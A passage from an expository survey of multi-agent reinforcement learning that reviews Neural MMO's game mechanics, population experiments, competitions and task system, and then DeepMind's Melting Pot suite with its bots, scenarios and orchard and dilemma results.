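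damage = m × offence × 15 / (15 + defence), rounded down

Here m is a multiplier that is higher for an attacker with the winning style. Suppose it is 1.5 with the winning style and 1 otherwise, and the attacker's offence is 30. Against a defence of 15, the attacker does 15 damage, or 22 with the winning style. Against a defence of 30, it does 10, or 15 with the winning style. In this example, doubling the defence exactly offsets the attacker's style advantage, so an agent that wants to fight also needs a way to get armour.

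### Professions and the market

At first, the only source of armour was the computer-controlled characters that version 1.5 introduced. Some are passive, some fight back when attacked, and some hunt down players. An agent that beats one can take its equipment. In version 2.0 these characters also carry tools, along with gold equal to their level.

Version 1.6 turned this into an economy, with five gathering professions alongside the three combat ones. In the current version, fishing produces rations, which restore food and water, and herbalism produces poultices, which restore health. Prospecting, carving and alchemy each produce ammunition for one combat style. An agent needs the right tool to gather the better goods. Items come in ten levels. To catch a level 3 fish, for example, an agent needs a level 3 rod and enough fishing skill to use it, but any agent with at least one skill at level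 3 can eat the fish. Each new level takes about twice as much experience as the last, so an agent can't progress in every profession within a ten-minute game.

The wiki gives the example of a team that wants level 5 arrows. Its carver needs a level 5 axe, which powerful computer-controlled characters sometimes drop. The team therefore needs a well-equipped archer to beat one, and the archer will do better with healing potions from a herbalist teammate.

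Agents can also buy what they need. When a seller lists an item at a price in gold, the item leaves the seller's inventory immediately, and any agent on the map can buy it without meeting the seller. Agents see only the cheapest current offer for each item at each level, so they don't notice sellers who ask for more. The value of a carver's arrows depends on how many archers there are and how many other carvers are selling.

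Suarez and Isola (2022), in *Specialization and Exchange in Neural MMO*, argue that this creates a feedback loop, because each profession needs goods that others produce and uses them to make better goods for sale. They hope the design will help researchers study emergent specialisation, which they define as the ability to choose and stick to a long-term strategy that fills a niche left by other learners. They supplied scripted agents for each profession, but these follow their assigned profession whether or not it is profitable, so they do not show whether learning agents would specialise.

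### The 2019 population experiments

Suarez and colleagues ran their 2019 experiments long before there was any trade. They gave agents a reward of 1 for each tick they stayed alive, and nothing for eating, exploring or killing. The networks were small, with 50,000 to 100,000 parameters, and the training method was a basic policy gradient, a simpler relative of PPO. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that lives for T more ticks collects

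1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(T−1) = 100 × (1 − 0.99^T)

This comes to 63 for 100 ticks and 87 for 200, and can never exceed 100. Agents therefore gain a lot by surviving the next 200 or so ticks and very little by preparing for anything later.

Each experiment ran in 100 worlds, and one agent entered each world per tick until it was full. Agents of the same *species* shared one policy, and "population" here means all the agents in a world. For the main comparison, Suarez and colleagues trained populations of up to 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents.

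Average lifetime can't show which population learned most, because an agent with 127 skilled rivals may die sooner than a less skilled agent with 15 weak ones. Suarez and colleagues therefore put agents from two experiments into the same worlds and compared how long each side lived. They borrowed the idea from online games, whose operators sometimes merge the players of several servers. Agents from the larger population always lived longer, regardless of how many agents were in the test.

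However, the experiment changed population size and number of species together. The population of 16 had one species and the population of 128 had eight, so agents from the larger one had met more rivals and more kinds of rival. We can't tell from the tournaments which of these helped. The larger population's win is more impressive because its species had to split a fixed batch of experience, so each learned from less data per update.

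To separate the effects of the number of agents and the number of species, Suarez and colleagues switched to a single fixed map. As the number of agents rose, they covered more of the map. As the number of species rose, each tended to settle in its own region. A single species made one path deep into the map, while eight species made many shallower ones. Suarez and colleagues argue that because agents can't out-compete copies of themselves, a species looks for an area with enough food for all its members. In their 2020 paper, they report that this separation had stopped increasing by 32 species, when the agents had exhausted the available ways to explore.

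The evidence for both effects is maps of where agents walked, and the regions were clear only in settings where agents didn't benefit from meeting each other. Suarez and colleagues call the effect niche formation and compare it with mastering a single craft, but the maps show only that the species lived in different places, not that they had different skills.

The agents learned to take account of each other. Suarez and colleagues placed an imaginary second agent on each visible tile in turn and recorded how the first agent's value estimate changed. After a few minutes of training, these changes formed a bull's-eye pattern centred on the first agent, which means that it had learned to avoid other agents.

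### Is competition a "curriculum magnifier"?

Suarez and colleagues conclude from the 2019 results that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". They compare this to nature, where living things compete everywhere, but jungles produce more species than deserts, and deserts more than the highest mountains. Competition produces variety only where the surroundings allow it, so they argue that rivals can't produce interesting behaviour in a game that doesn't allow for it. They therefore copied a genre of game already known to keep people interested for hundreds of hours.

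It is hard to dispute that competition can't teach agents skills their world gives them no way to use. Hide-and-seek agents ran out of new strategies once they had exhausted the objects in their world, and no amount of competition would have taught Neural MMO's 2019 agents to trade when there was no market. The further claim that rivals magnify what agents can learn from the world is about how competition and the world's richness combine, so testing it would require comparing few and many rivals in both a poor world and a rich one. If the claim is right, competition should help a lot in the rich world and hardly at all in the poor one.

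Nobody on the project ran that experiment. The closest comparison is between fixed and generated maps, and it doesn't support the metaphor of competition as a magnifier. On the fixed map, larger populations explored more. When Suarez and colleagues generated a new map for each world, populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored well, and the effect of population size largely disappeared. If competition magnified what the world offered, we would expect population size to matter more in the more varied world. Crowding and generated terrain look more like substitutes, since either one is enough to get agents to explore.

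Suarez and colleagues argue that learning a policy that holds up under pressure is probably harder than covering the map. The tournaments support this, because larger populations kept winning when the maps varied. Agents from small populations had brittle policies that failed against stronger competition, even when the number of opponents was similar. So on generated maps, competition seems mainly to have taught agents to cope with competitors, which is useful but a narrower result than competition magnifying a curriculum.

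### Larger populations and the order of skills

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) revisited the effect of population size in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*. They used PPO with one policy shared by all agents, which removes the problem of counting species. They turned off combat, left foraging and skill levels on, and trained for one day with populations capped at 4, 32 or 256 agents.

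| Maximum population in training | Average lifetime, in ticks | Average distance travelled from the start, in tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 7.7 |
| 32 | 144 | 11.4 |
| 256 | 227 | 15.4 |

Agents trained in small populations ate whatever grew near their starting point, and when Suarez and colleagues put more of them on the map at test time, they overcrowded it and starved. Agents trained in the largest population learned to cross the map to find food that others weren't eating. This is better evidence than the 2019 tournaments that the number of rivals matters in itself. The evidence is limited because the researchers fixed the training time, and a world with 256 agents may generate more experience in a day. The result also came from a very simple world, so competition doesn't need a complex environment to be useful.

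A later experiment used all the game systems of version 1.5, with up to 256 agents on maps of 128 × 128 tiles. The only reward was −1 for dying. The agents first learned to forage and explore. Next they learned to fight each other, and their foraging scores and lifetimes fell. Last, they learned to target passive computer-controlled characters, which drop armour and don't fight back.

The fall in lifetime doesn't mean that the agents got worse. Trained foragers who couldn't fight lived 132 ticks on average among other foragers, while trained fighters lived only 52 because they lived among other fighters. Reward can go down while every agent improves, so it is a poor guide to progress in a world like this. Suarez and colleagues therefore track several measures at once and recommend comparing policies in tournaments against opponents of known skill.

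The paper attributes the order in which agents learn skills to an autocurriculum, in which competition pushes agents to use everything the game offers. This is plausible, since armour is more useful when your neighbours can kill you. But part of the order would probably appear without rivals, because an agent that starves early never gets to fight, and only agents that can win a fight can get armour. The paper has no run with a single agent or with rivals that never learn, either of which would have shown how much of the sequence comes from competition.

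Agents did not learn more skills when they had more space and more rivals. On maps of 1,024 × 1,024 tiles with up to 1,024 agents, they went through much the same stages as on the small maps, then got worse as training continued. Agents trained on the small maps survived for 73 ticks on the large maps, compared with 57 for agents trained there.

Competition had not taught the agents to forage very well. Suarez and colleagues wrote a simple program that searches for the best route to food and water and ignores other agents. Among copies of itself, it survived for 252 ticks on small maps and 3,224 on large ones, compared with 132 and 356 for the trained foragers. Some of the weakness came from the training software. After the team made it more stable, the trained fighters' skill rating rose from 1150 to 1600, passing a scripted fighter rated 1500. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning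 95% of the time. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural MMO*, Suarez (2024) says the project's largest discovery is that standard methods with limited computing power can go so far on complex tasks. A poor result in this world may therefore be due more to the learner than to the curriculum.

### How many maps it takes

The 2021 experiments also varied the number of generated training maps. Agents trained on one map lived 66 ticks on it and only 53 on unseen maps. With 32 training maps, they lived 62 ticks on both training and unseen maps, and 256 maps gave the same result. On Procgen, closing the gap between training and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels.

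Suarez and colleagues suggest that a single Neural MMO map is equivalent to many levels. Agents start all around the edge and see only seven tiles in each direction, so each map offers about 32 starting positions whose views don't overlap, and 32 maps offer about 1,000. They also suspect that Procgen requires more levels because its agents have to learn from images.

Agents trained on 16,384 maps lived only 52 ticks in training and 53 on unseen maps, but they defeated three times as many computer-controlled characters for their equipment as agents trained on 32 maps. Suarez and colleagues conclude that random maps are an effective curriculum. The lifetimes show only that variety prevents memorising, which Procgen had already shown. The extra equipment is more interesting because it suggests that variety helped agents reach a later skill. However, this evidence comes from one comparison, in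 which the two runs had similar but not precisely controlled training times.

### What a reward for survival leaves out

Suarez and colleagues added teams in 2021, training 128 agents in teams of four with a shared reward. Little happened until they prevented agents from attacking teammates and added a reward for attacking anyone else. The teams then learned to split into pairs and fight other pairs, which Suarez and colleagues themselves don't consider very sophisticated.

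They still expected that adding more game systems would lead to more complex behaviour. Version 1.6 was a fair test of this, since it added more rules than any other release. Suárez and colleagues (2023) report that in the competition that followed, even the best entries did not use all of the game's systems, and agents within a team specialised only to a limited extent.

Neural MMO's developers now think survival is so broad a goal that it always favours a few dominant strategies, and that balancing the game against this is difficult. With survival as the only reward, fishing or trading is worth learning only if it keeps an agent alive longer than spending the same time on foraging or fighting would. Learning a new profession takes time immediately, but the benefits come much later, when discounting has removed most of their value. Agents can therefore have no reason to learn most of the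 available skills, however many rivals they have. Version 2.0 therefore kept the world as it was and let researchers assign tasks, such as reaching a certain level in a profession or putting on a hat of a certain quality.

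## Neural MMO: assigned tasks and what the competitions showed

Neural MMO's developers have tested its goals mainly through public competitions, in which hundreds of people trained agents for the same world. Suarez recalls in his thesis that a small contest in 2021 drew more than 200 sign-ups but only a handful of capable entries. Two contests in 2022 each received more than 1,600 submissions. The organisers changed the goal between those two contests and again in 2023, when they gave every agent its own task.

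### The 2022 competitions and their fixed goals

In both 2022 contests, 16 teams of eight agents competed on a generated map of 128 × 128 tiles. Each entry was a program that controlled a whole team and could use everything its eight members saw. In the main event the other 15 teams belonged to other entrants, so the opponents, like the maps, were held out.

The first competition took place at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference. Teams scored points for four goals over 1,024 ticks (Chen, Yu et al., 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*).

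| Goal | 4 points | 10 points | 21 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the map | 32 metres | 64 metres | 127 metres |
| Raise a foraging skill | level 20 | level 35 | level 50 |
| Acquire equipment | level 1 | level 10 | level 20 |
| Defeat other players | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A team earned points only for the hardest level it reached on each goal, so a perfect score was 84. One agent could earn points for the whole team of eight, which gave teams a reason to send one member exploring while another fought.

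The leading entries relied mostly on standard reinforcement learning and a lot of game-specific engineering. Four of them scored about 69 points in different ways. For example, zhangzhang did well at defeating players but was short of equipment, while kongkong was strong in foraging and equipment. Chen and colleagues take these differences between teams as evidence that the game allows many tactics. They give less evidence of division of labour within a team, apart from maps in which some teams scattered at the start and met in the centre while others travelled together.

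Hand-written programs led at first, but trained agents overtook them, and did so sooner against the stronger built-in opponents. Opponents also affected how a policy behaved. The winning entry, passerby, explored much more of the map among weak teams than among strong ones.

The organisers thought the exact goals and an unbalanced combat system had kept the strategies dull. For the NeurIPS contest later that year, they switched to version 1.6, with its professions and market, and dropped the four goals. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams now earned points for surviving and for killing opponents. The team that lasted longest earned 10 points, the next seven earned 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the rest earned nothing. Teams also earned half a point for each opponent they killed with the final blow.

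With 120 opponents on the map, kills could in theory earn a team 60 points. Most entrants concentrated on the 10 points for survival and avoided fights, which left them weak late in the game, when the fog closed in and they had to fight. The winner, realikun, attacked more, grew stronger than the cautious teams and came first on every track. Attacking was not enough by itself, since another entrant, passerby, also fought a lot but took more damage and survived less often.

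Only three entries won all ten of their games against the organisers' own trained teams. The organisers trained these teams in stages, first rewarding basic skills such as attacking, gathering and escaping the fog, which produced capable fighters that cooperated badly. They then continued training with an additional reward to improve cooperation. This is a handmade curriculum, but Liu and colleagues don't compare it with giving all the rewards from the start, so we can't tell whether the order mattered.

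The agents did trade. They mostly kept weapons and healing items for themselves and put other things on the market because their inventories were small. Sellers asked more for higher-level weapons, and they sometimes cut the price of the best tools when a high price seemed unlikely to attract a buyer. Liu and colleagues call this behavior human-like and surprising. The designers had hoped for more than the sale of spare items to free up space. They wanted agents to produce goods because others would buy them.

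The developers introduced assigned tasks in version 2.0 to stop a few survival strategies from dominating. An agent receives its task only when the game starts, so its policy must be able to fish, fight or make money, depending on the task.

### How a task works

Version 2.0 builds its tasks out of the *game state*, a record of the whole world at the current tick, including every agent's position and skills and every item's owner and level. A *predicate* is a short function that reads the game state and returns a number from 0 to 1 showing how fully a condition is met. A *task* combines a predicate with particular settings, the agents who must satisfy it and a rule for rewarding them.

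Suppose a team of eight has to be fully equipped for ranged combat at level 3. Each agent needs a hat, a top, a bottom, a bow and arrows, all of level 3 or higher. The predicate uses the game state to count the agents who have all five equipped, then divides by eight. It returns 0.25 when two agents are fully equipped and 0.375 when three are. Agents earn small rewards as the value rises and a further reward for completing the task.

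The choice of predicate matters a lot to agents that are just starting to learn. In this version, an agent with four of the five pieces adds nothing, so the first reward comes late. A predicate that counted individual pieces would have the same end goal but give 0.025 for each of the 40 pieces, starting with the first hat, so the agents would have much more to learn from on the way.

A task's settings also let researchers control its difficulty. Changing level 3 to level 1 or level 8 makes the task easier or harder without new code. A program can therefore assign level 1 hat tasks before level 2 ones, which a Procgen teacher cannot do.

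### Telling one policy what to do

A policy that might receive any of a thousand tasks needs an input that identifies its current task. Because every predicate is ordinary program code, the developers can feed the code to a language model, which converts it into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that becomes part of the policy's input (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*).

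The language model runs only before play begins, so the policy can stay small. The organisers' baseline policy has 3.9 million parameters, about a million of them in the layer that processes the task vector.

Tasks with the same predicate get similar vectors even if their settings differ, and tasks with different predicates get vectors that are far apart. A policy that has learned to defeat two agents should therefore partly transfer to the task of defeating five. The weakness is that tasks with similar code can differ in difficulty. The code for equipping a level 1 hat is nearly the same as for a level 10 hat, but an agent needs far more skill and time to get the level 10 hat.

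### The 2023 competition

The NeurIPS 2023 contest tested whether agents could handle tasks they had never practised. Each game was a free-for-all on a new map, with 128 agents that each received their own task at the start. The organisers supplied 1,297 training tasks, and easy ones such as eating and drinking came up more often to help agents learn the basics. They then tested agents on 63 mostly difficult tasks, which covered fighting, exploring, levelling up every skill, using every item and making money in the market.

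The training and test sets overlap by 22.3% if we compare only the predicates, and by 2.1% if we compare the settings too. So agents had often practised a task of the same type but almost never the exact task. Choe and colleagues argue that training directly on the hardest test tasks wouldn't have helped, because agents can't equip high-level items until they can do the earlier steps. Agents already did badly on the training tasks that involved medium-level items.

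Entrants could change the network, the learning algorithm and the rewards, but they had to train within the equivalent of eight hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU. To check the results, the organisers retrained the top five entries from scratch, which came to between 15 and 22 million steps each within that limit. Four of the five matched their original results. Mori fell somewhat short, which the organisers attributed to chance differences between random seeds.

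Standard training software expects a fixed number of agents, so developers usually fill in zeros for agents that have died. By the last quarter of a Neural MMO game, about 90% of the data could be zeros, leaving a small and erratic amount of real experience in each update. Leaving out the zeros did more than any other change to make the 2023 baseline usable.

In the preliminary stage, the organisers scored each entry in games where it controlled all 128 agents. In the final, nine entries shared each game, each controlling 14 agents, and two untrained agents brought the total to 128. The final used 256 maps that no entrant had trained on.

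| Entry | Main changes to the baseline | Tasks completed among copies of itself | Tasks completed in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 1,280 maps, rescaled inputs, one extra reward for varied activity | 17.09% | 25.21% |
| Yao Feng | 1,024 maps, memory, new rewards for health, experience, armour, damage and gold | 16.56% | 24.88% |
| Saidinesh | 128 new maps per run, memory, bonuses for kills, gathering and giving | 10.65% | 12.56% |
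| Mori | new rewards for health and task progress | 8.84% | 10.61% |
| Jimyhzhu | 256 maps, rescaled inputs | 8.14% | 10.07% |
| Baseline | | 5.98% | 6.39% |

Takeru completed about four times as many tasks as the baseline in the final, although its agents still failed about three-quarters of the time. The organisers declared a tie between Takeru and Yao Feng. This was sensible, because their scores differed by 0.33 points, which could easily be chance with the 25,200 attempts each entry made over the final's 1,800 games.

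The two leading entries did much better in the final than among copies of themselves. The copies were strong rivals for the same food and equipment, while most of their neighbours in the final were weaker. A completion rate in Neural MMO therefore depends on the other agents in the world, and we can't directly compare rates from different contests.

### Did the agents learn tasks, or did they learn to stay alive?

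Choe and colleagues ranked 86 submissions by how long their agents lived and again by how many tasks they completed. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

One explanation is that agents that survive longer have more chances to complete their tasks. In that case, much of the difference between entries came from how well they foraged and avoided danger, and the contest measured the old survival goal more than its designers intended. Another explanation is that well-trained policies are better at everything, so lifespan and task completion rise together without one causing the other. Both are probably true to some extent.

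The organisers could have tested whether agents followed their assigned tasks by giving some of them the wrong task vector and measuring how far their scores fell. If scores had hardly changed, the agents were mostly surviving and completing tasks by accident. The contest had no such test. Its results show that policies got much better at a mixed set of hard tasks, but not how much their behaviour depended on the tasks they were assigned.

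### What the winners changed

Most of the winners' gains came from changes to the network's inputs and rewards. Jianming Gao and Yunkun Li, the Takeru team, noticed that training the baseline was unstable and suspected that it handled some large numbers badly, so they rescaled quantities such as health and item level to run from 0 to 1. This and a few other changes made the baseline significantly better with its training otherwise unchanged. Larger and more fashionable network designs added little. Gao and Li concluded that the bottleneck was how rarely hard tasks produced a reward.

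Both leading entries trained on far more maps than the baseline's 128. Gao and Li did this because their agents' results varied a lot from map to map. In 2021, agents trained on 32 maps survived as well on new maps as on old ones, so assigned tasks may need more map variety than survival does. For example, an agent that has to find a certain ore depends more on the layout than one that can eat whatever is nearby. But the winners changed many things at once, and nobody trained the same entry on both 128 and 1,280 maps.

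The co-winners disagreed about a baseline bonus for causing many kinds of game event, such as dealing damage, using items, and buying and selling. Gao and Li kept it and found that it helped with tasks of every type. Yao Feng found it not very useful and replaced it with five others, including one tied to an agent's best skill to encourage specialisation. Their tie suggests there is more than one way to get agents to try out the game's systems. Mori finished fourth even though a coding error gave its agents a small bonus for dying.

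Both winners also stopped their agents from giving items or gold to other agents, though agents could still trade on the market. In a contest where each agent has its own task, a gift helps only a competitor, and removing the option leaves fewer useless actions to try. Saidinesh rewarded giving to encourage coordination and finished with half the winners' score, though it differed from them in many other ways. The result is awkward for anyone studying cooperation, because the best-scoring entries had disabled giving.

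### The curriculum track that did not happen

The organisers had planned a separate track on choosing training tasks, which would have been the project's most direct test of curricula. Suarez writes that Stability AI, the company behind the project's main sponsor, promised 150,000 hours of A100 time and then withdrew 90% of its support. The organisers had to effectively drop the track and rewrite the evaluation while the contest was running. Another partner then cut most of its spending on advertising and development. Suarez accepts some of the blame for technical and management mistakes. The contest ended with about 200 submissions.

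The remaining evidence about curricula is anecdotal. Kun Zhang, the entrant behind Mori, tried generating a curriculum, improved little on the baseline and turned to rewards instead. Gao and Li trained in two stages, first with settings that produced more reward from hard tasks and then with the evaluation settings, but this was no better overall than using one set of settings throughout. These were brief attempts made under a deadline, so they are weak evidence about whether a better curriculum would work.

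Gao and Li found that the baseline ended each training game when only eight agents were left, to save time. Hard tasks tend to give their rewards late in the game, so this removed experience the agents needed. Gao and Li let the games run to the last agent instead.

### Meta MMO and policies that play several games

*Massively Multiagent Minigames for Training Generalist Agents* (Choe, Sullivan and Suárez, 2024) extended the idea of one policy for many goals from varied tasks to varied rules. Its platform, Meta MMO, lets a researcher switch parts of Neural MMO on and off, such as food, combat or the market, and set the map size and the conditions for winning. The paper presents seven small games built with the platform, including the earlier contests. In Protect the King, a team is out as soon as its leader dies. In King of the Hill, a team has to seize and hold the centre tile. Sandwich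 has no foraging, and teams fight each other while computer-controlled characters attack from the edge and the centre.

Several of these games can get harder during training. The map in Race to the Center can grow from 40 × 40 tiles to 128 × 128, the time a team must hold the hill can rise from 10 ticks to 200, and the number of attackers in Sandwich can increase. Choe and colleagues used these settings to train their agents, but they didn't compare rising difficulty with fixed difficulty in their main experiments.

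Those experiments compared *specialists*, each trained on one game, with *generalists* trained on several. Both used PPO and practised against older versions of themselves. One generalist learned the three games that use all of Neural MMO's rules, and another learned simpler games with fewer rules. Choe and colleagues put trained agents into the same games and rated them by who won. After equal practice at a given game, the generalists matched or beat the specialists, with the clearest advantage in harder games such as Protect the King and King of the Hill. The researchers had expected a single policy to manage only one game, and were surprised that the approach worked at all.

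This is good evidence that skills carry over from one game to another, since practice at other games could easily have interfered with learning the target game. It doesn't show that generalists need less training, because a generalist trained for 400 million steps in total and each specialist for about 100 million. The generalist therefore had the same amount of practice at the target game, plus a lot of practice at other games. The games also share their maps, controls and much of their content, which makes them more similar than, say, two Procgen games.

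The same policy also played differently when the rules changed. In King of the Hill, where agents need food and a tile takes time to regrow, teammates spread out to forage. In Sandwich, where agents don't need food, teammates moved in tight formation. The policy had therefore learned to respond to its situation, and the change matches what Neural MMO's designers expect from scarcity. However, the two games also differ in team size, map size and number of attackers, so scarcity may not explain the whole change.

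Longer training did not make the assigned tasks easy. On the 2023 test tasks, the best agents completed fewer than 16% after about 100 million steps of practice on tasks. Takeru had reached 17.09% among copies of itself after about a fifth as many steps. The two tests aren't identical, and an agent's score can stay flat as it improves if its rivals improve too. Still, Choe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, after years of contests, the best agents were good at only a few tasks, could not reach high levels and did not play well as teams.

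### Neural MMO 3

The current version, Neural MMO 3, is a rewrite in C that Suarez released as part of PufferLib, his company's open-source reinforcement learning software. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes a game that keeps generated maps, foraging, combat, levelling, equipment and trade, and supports hundreds to thousands of agents, up from 128 in the standard game.

Version 3 simplifies how an agent sees and acts. In version 2, an agent with every system switched on had to work through separate lists for attack styles, targets, items, prices and several hundred market offers. In version 3, according to the software guide *available environments*, it sees an 11-by-15-tile patch of map and some facts about itself, and picks from a single list of actions. This looks like a sensible change, since the best entries in an earlier contest gained by cleaning up inputs and deleting useless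 actions.

The learning software changed too. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* describes a trainer that can replay some stretches of play more often, choosing those where results were better or worse than predicted. This resembles level replay, but it works on fragments of a game instead of whole levels. It can greatly improve results where rewards are rare, which is what held back the 2023 entrants on hard tasks, but it doesn't help in every world.

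The largest run on this software trained agents in Neural MMO 3 for 640 billion steps, in three days and eight hours on six consumer graphics cards. Suarez puts this at about 12,000 years of play. By the same reckoning, the 2023 contest entries had three to five months. He does not report how well the agents played at the end, so the run is evidence of how much training researchers can now do, but not yet of what agents learn from it.

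If agents with that much experience still ignore professions or trade, lack of practice will be a poor explanation.

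## Melting Pot: testing agents with unfamiliar partners

Scores from different Neural MMO contests are hard to compare because the opponents differ. Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games from DeepMind, tests every agent with the same set of unfamiliar co-players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) because no standard test measured how well multi-agent training prepares agents for new situations.

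### The same game with different players

Leibo and colleagues call each game a *substrate*, which covers the map, the objects and the rules. The agents under test are the *focal population*. The *background population* is a set of bots that the researchers trained beforehand and kept away from the focal agents. Putting some of each into one game makes a test, or *scenario*:

substrate + background population = scenario

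Agents can train on the substrate without limit, but only with each other. They can't learn during the test, so they have to rely on what they learned in training. Procgen, by contrast, holds out levels rather than partners. If an agent does well in training but badly in a scenario, the unfamiliar partners are the likely reason.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars have to cope with both. Melting Pot therefore has *resident* scenarios, in which focal agents outnumber the bots, and *visitor* scenarios, in which the bots outnumber them. A third kind has no bots, and every player is a copy of one focal agent, which tests what happens if everyone behaves the way that agent does.

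The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) raised this to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios. Some games are purely competitive or purely cooperative, but most are in between. In Clean Up, for example, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, and each player would rather somebody else did it. Version 2.0 also added games in which players have different roles, such as Daycare, where a child can't reach fruit on trees and a parent can't tell which fruit the child likes.

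Melting Pot uses little procedural generation. Designers drew most of the maps by hand, and the map usually stays the same from one episode to the next, apart from details such as where coins or ore appear. Territory: Inside Out is an exception. It generates a new maze for every episode, so players have to work out new borders each time. Predator Prey: Random Forest has randomly placed patches of tall grass, which predators must run around. Melting Pot belongs in this comparison because it thoroughly varies the players rather than the terrain.

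### Training the bots

To make each bot, a designer imagines how a stranger might behave and chooses a reward that will produce that behaviour. Training the bots is easier than training the focal agents, because the designer can reward events inside the simulator, such as one player hitting another with a beam, while focal agents learn only from pixels and the game's normal reward.

When a behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, the researchers train a bot on several simple goals and write a short program that switches between them. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans the river only when other players are cleaning. Finally, the researchers watch each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't do what they intended.

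The hardest case was Commons Harvest: Partnership, in which two players must each guard one entrance to a room of apples and trust each other not to take too many. Leibo and colleagues knew that existing agents had great difficulty learning this, so they couldn't train trustworthy partners directly. Instead, they penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room, and the bots learned to treat the line as a wall and look after their own halves. To a focal agent, such a bot looks like a trustworthy partner. Bots can therefore test for abilities that no current agent has, provided researchers find an indirect way to train the behaviour the test needs.

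### A shared orchard, step by step

Commons Harvest: Open is an example of a Melting Pot test. In version 1, sixteen players share a field of apples for 1,000 steps, and each apple is worth 1 point to whoever eats it. The agents aren't told the rules. Each player sees an 88 × 88 pixel image covering nine rows of the map ahead, one row behind and five columns to each side. It can move, turn and fire a beam that temporarily removes another player from the game.

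An eaten apple can grow back, but the chance depends on how many apples remain within two tiles of it.

| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowing per step | Average wait | Chance of regrowing within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 2.5% | 40 steps | 92% |
| Two | 0.5% | 200 steps | 39% |
| One | 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 10% |
| None | 0 | never | 0 |

A forest tile in the first Neural MMO also had a 2.5% chance of regrowing, regardless of how bare the surrounding forest was. In this Melting Pot game, players who eat a whole patch destroy it for the rest of the game. A player alone would have no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the game was nearly over. With fifteen others around, it has little reason to leave the apple, because another player may take it.

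The first scenario has 14 focal agents and two bots that tend to fire their beams and eat as much as they can. The second has ten focal agents and six of these bots. The focal agents do best if they eat sparingly and use their beams to keep the bots away from the patches.

The score is the average return of the focal agents only:

focal score = (sum of the focal agents' returns) / (number of focal agents)

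Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on every game for a billion steps per agent. One was V-MPO, which had done well on single-player games. Each algorithm had a *selfish* version, in which agents keep their own rewards, and a *prosocial* version, in which the players share rewards during training. The table shows how many apples each focal agent collected on average.

| Players in the field | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Agents acting at random |
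|---|---|---|---|
| 16 agents that trained together | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| 14 focal agents, two bots | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 focal agents, six bots | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| 16 copies of one agent | 16.3 | 65.9 | 30.3 |

Selfish agents playing only with each other did worse after a billion steps of training than agents acting at random. They had learned to eat so quickly that the orchard collapsed, while random agents eat so inefficiently that the apples keep growing. Prosocial agents did four times as well as selfish ones because they learned restraint, but they hadn't learned to defend the orchard against anyone who lacked it. They lost almost two-thirds of their apples when playing with two unrestrained bots, and with six bots they did slightly worse than the selfish agents, whose scores were already low.

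To average across games, Leibo and colleagues normalise scores much as the Procgen paper did, except that 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best results that any agent got in the scenario. They include random agents as a rough lower limit and *exploiters* as a rough upper limit. Exploiters are selfish agents that train directly on the test scenario, which is otherwise forbidden. With two bots in the orchard, prosocial V-MPO has the best result and so scores 1, while selfish V-MPO scores (16.2 − 10.1) / (24.5 − 10.1) = 0.42. The exploiter got only 16.1 apples, since practising against the bots doesn't help an agent that destroys the orchard itself. A score of 1 here means 24.5 apples, when the same agents could collect 65.7 without the bots, so the normalised score shows which agent did best but very little about how well an agent could do.

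Agapiou and colleagues list other cases where the normalised scores are misleading. In Coins, random agents do so badly that every trained agent looks good, although none learned to cooperate. In one set of cooking scenarios, random agents beat all the trained ones because the random agents stayed out of the skilled bots' way.

### Selfish agents, prosocial agents and strangers

Selfish agents can also do badly with unfamiliar partners. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from the walls they have painted in their own colour. They can leave each other alone, or break through the walls and knock neighbours out for the rest of the game. Selfish agents trained with A3C, an older and simpler algorithm, earned 236.3 each when playing among themselves. With one aggressive bot in the game they earned 186.4, and a single agent placed among eight aggressive bots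 earned 27.3. An exploiter in the same position earned 273.4, so a much higher score was possible. The A3C agents had settled into peaceful play with each other and never needed to defend themselves.

Across the whole suite, prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones with strangers. Leibo and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting. Prosocial agents train only with cooperators, so they never learn how to respond to players who exploit them. Sharing rewards also makes it hard for an agent to tell whether its own actions helped, and some agents become lazy because they are rewarded anyway. Clean Up is among the important exceptions. Selfish agents never learned to keep the river clean there, and only prosocial agents did much better than chance.

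Part of the gap comes from what the score rewards. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when two players meet, their rewards depend on the mix each is carrying. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If a player carrying three "cooperate" tokens and one "defect" token meets one carrying only "defect" tokens, the first gets 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the second gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25.

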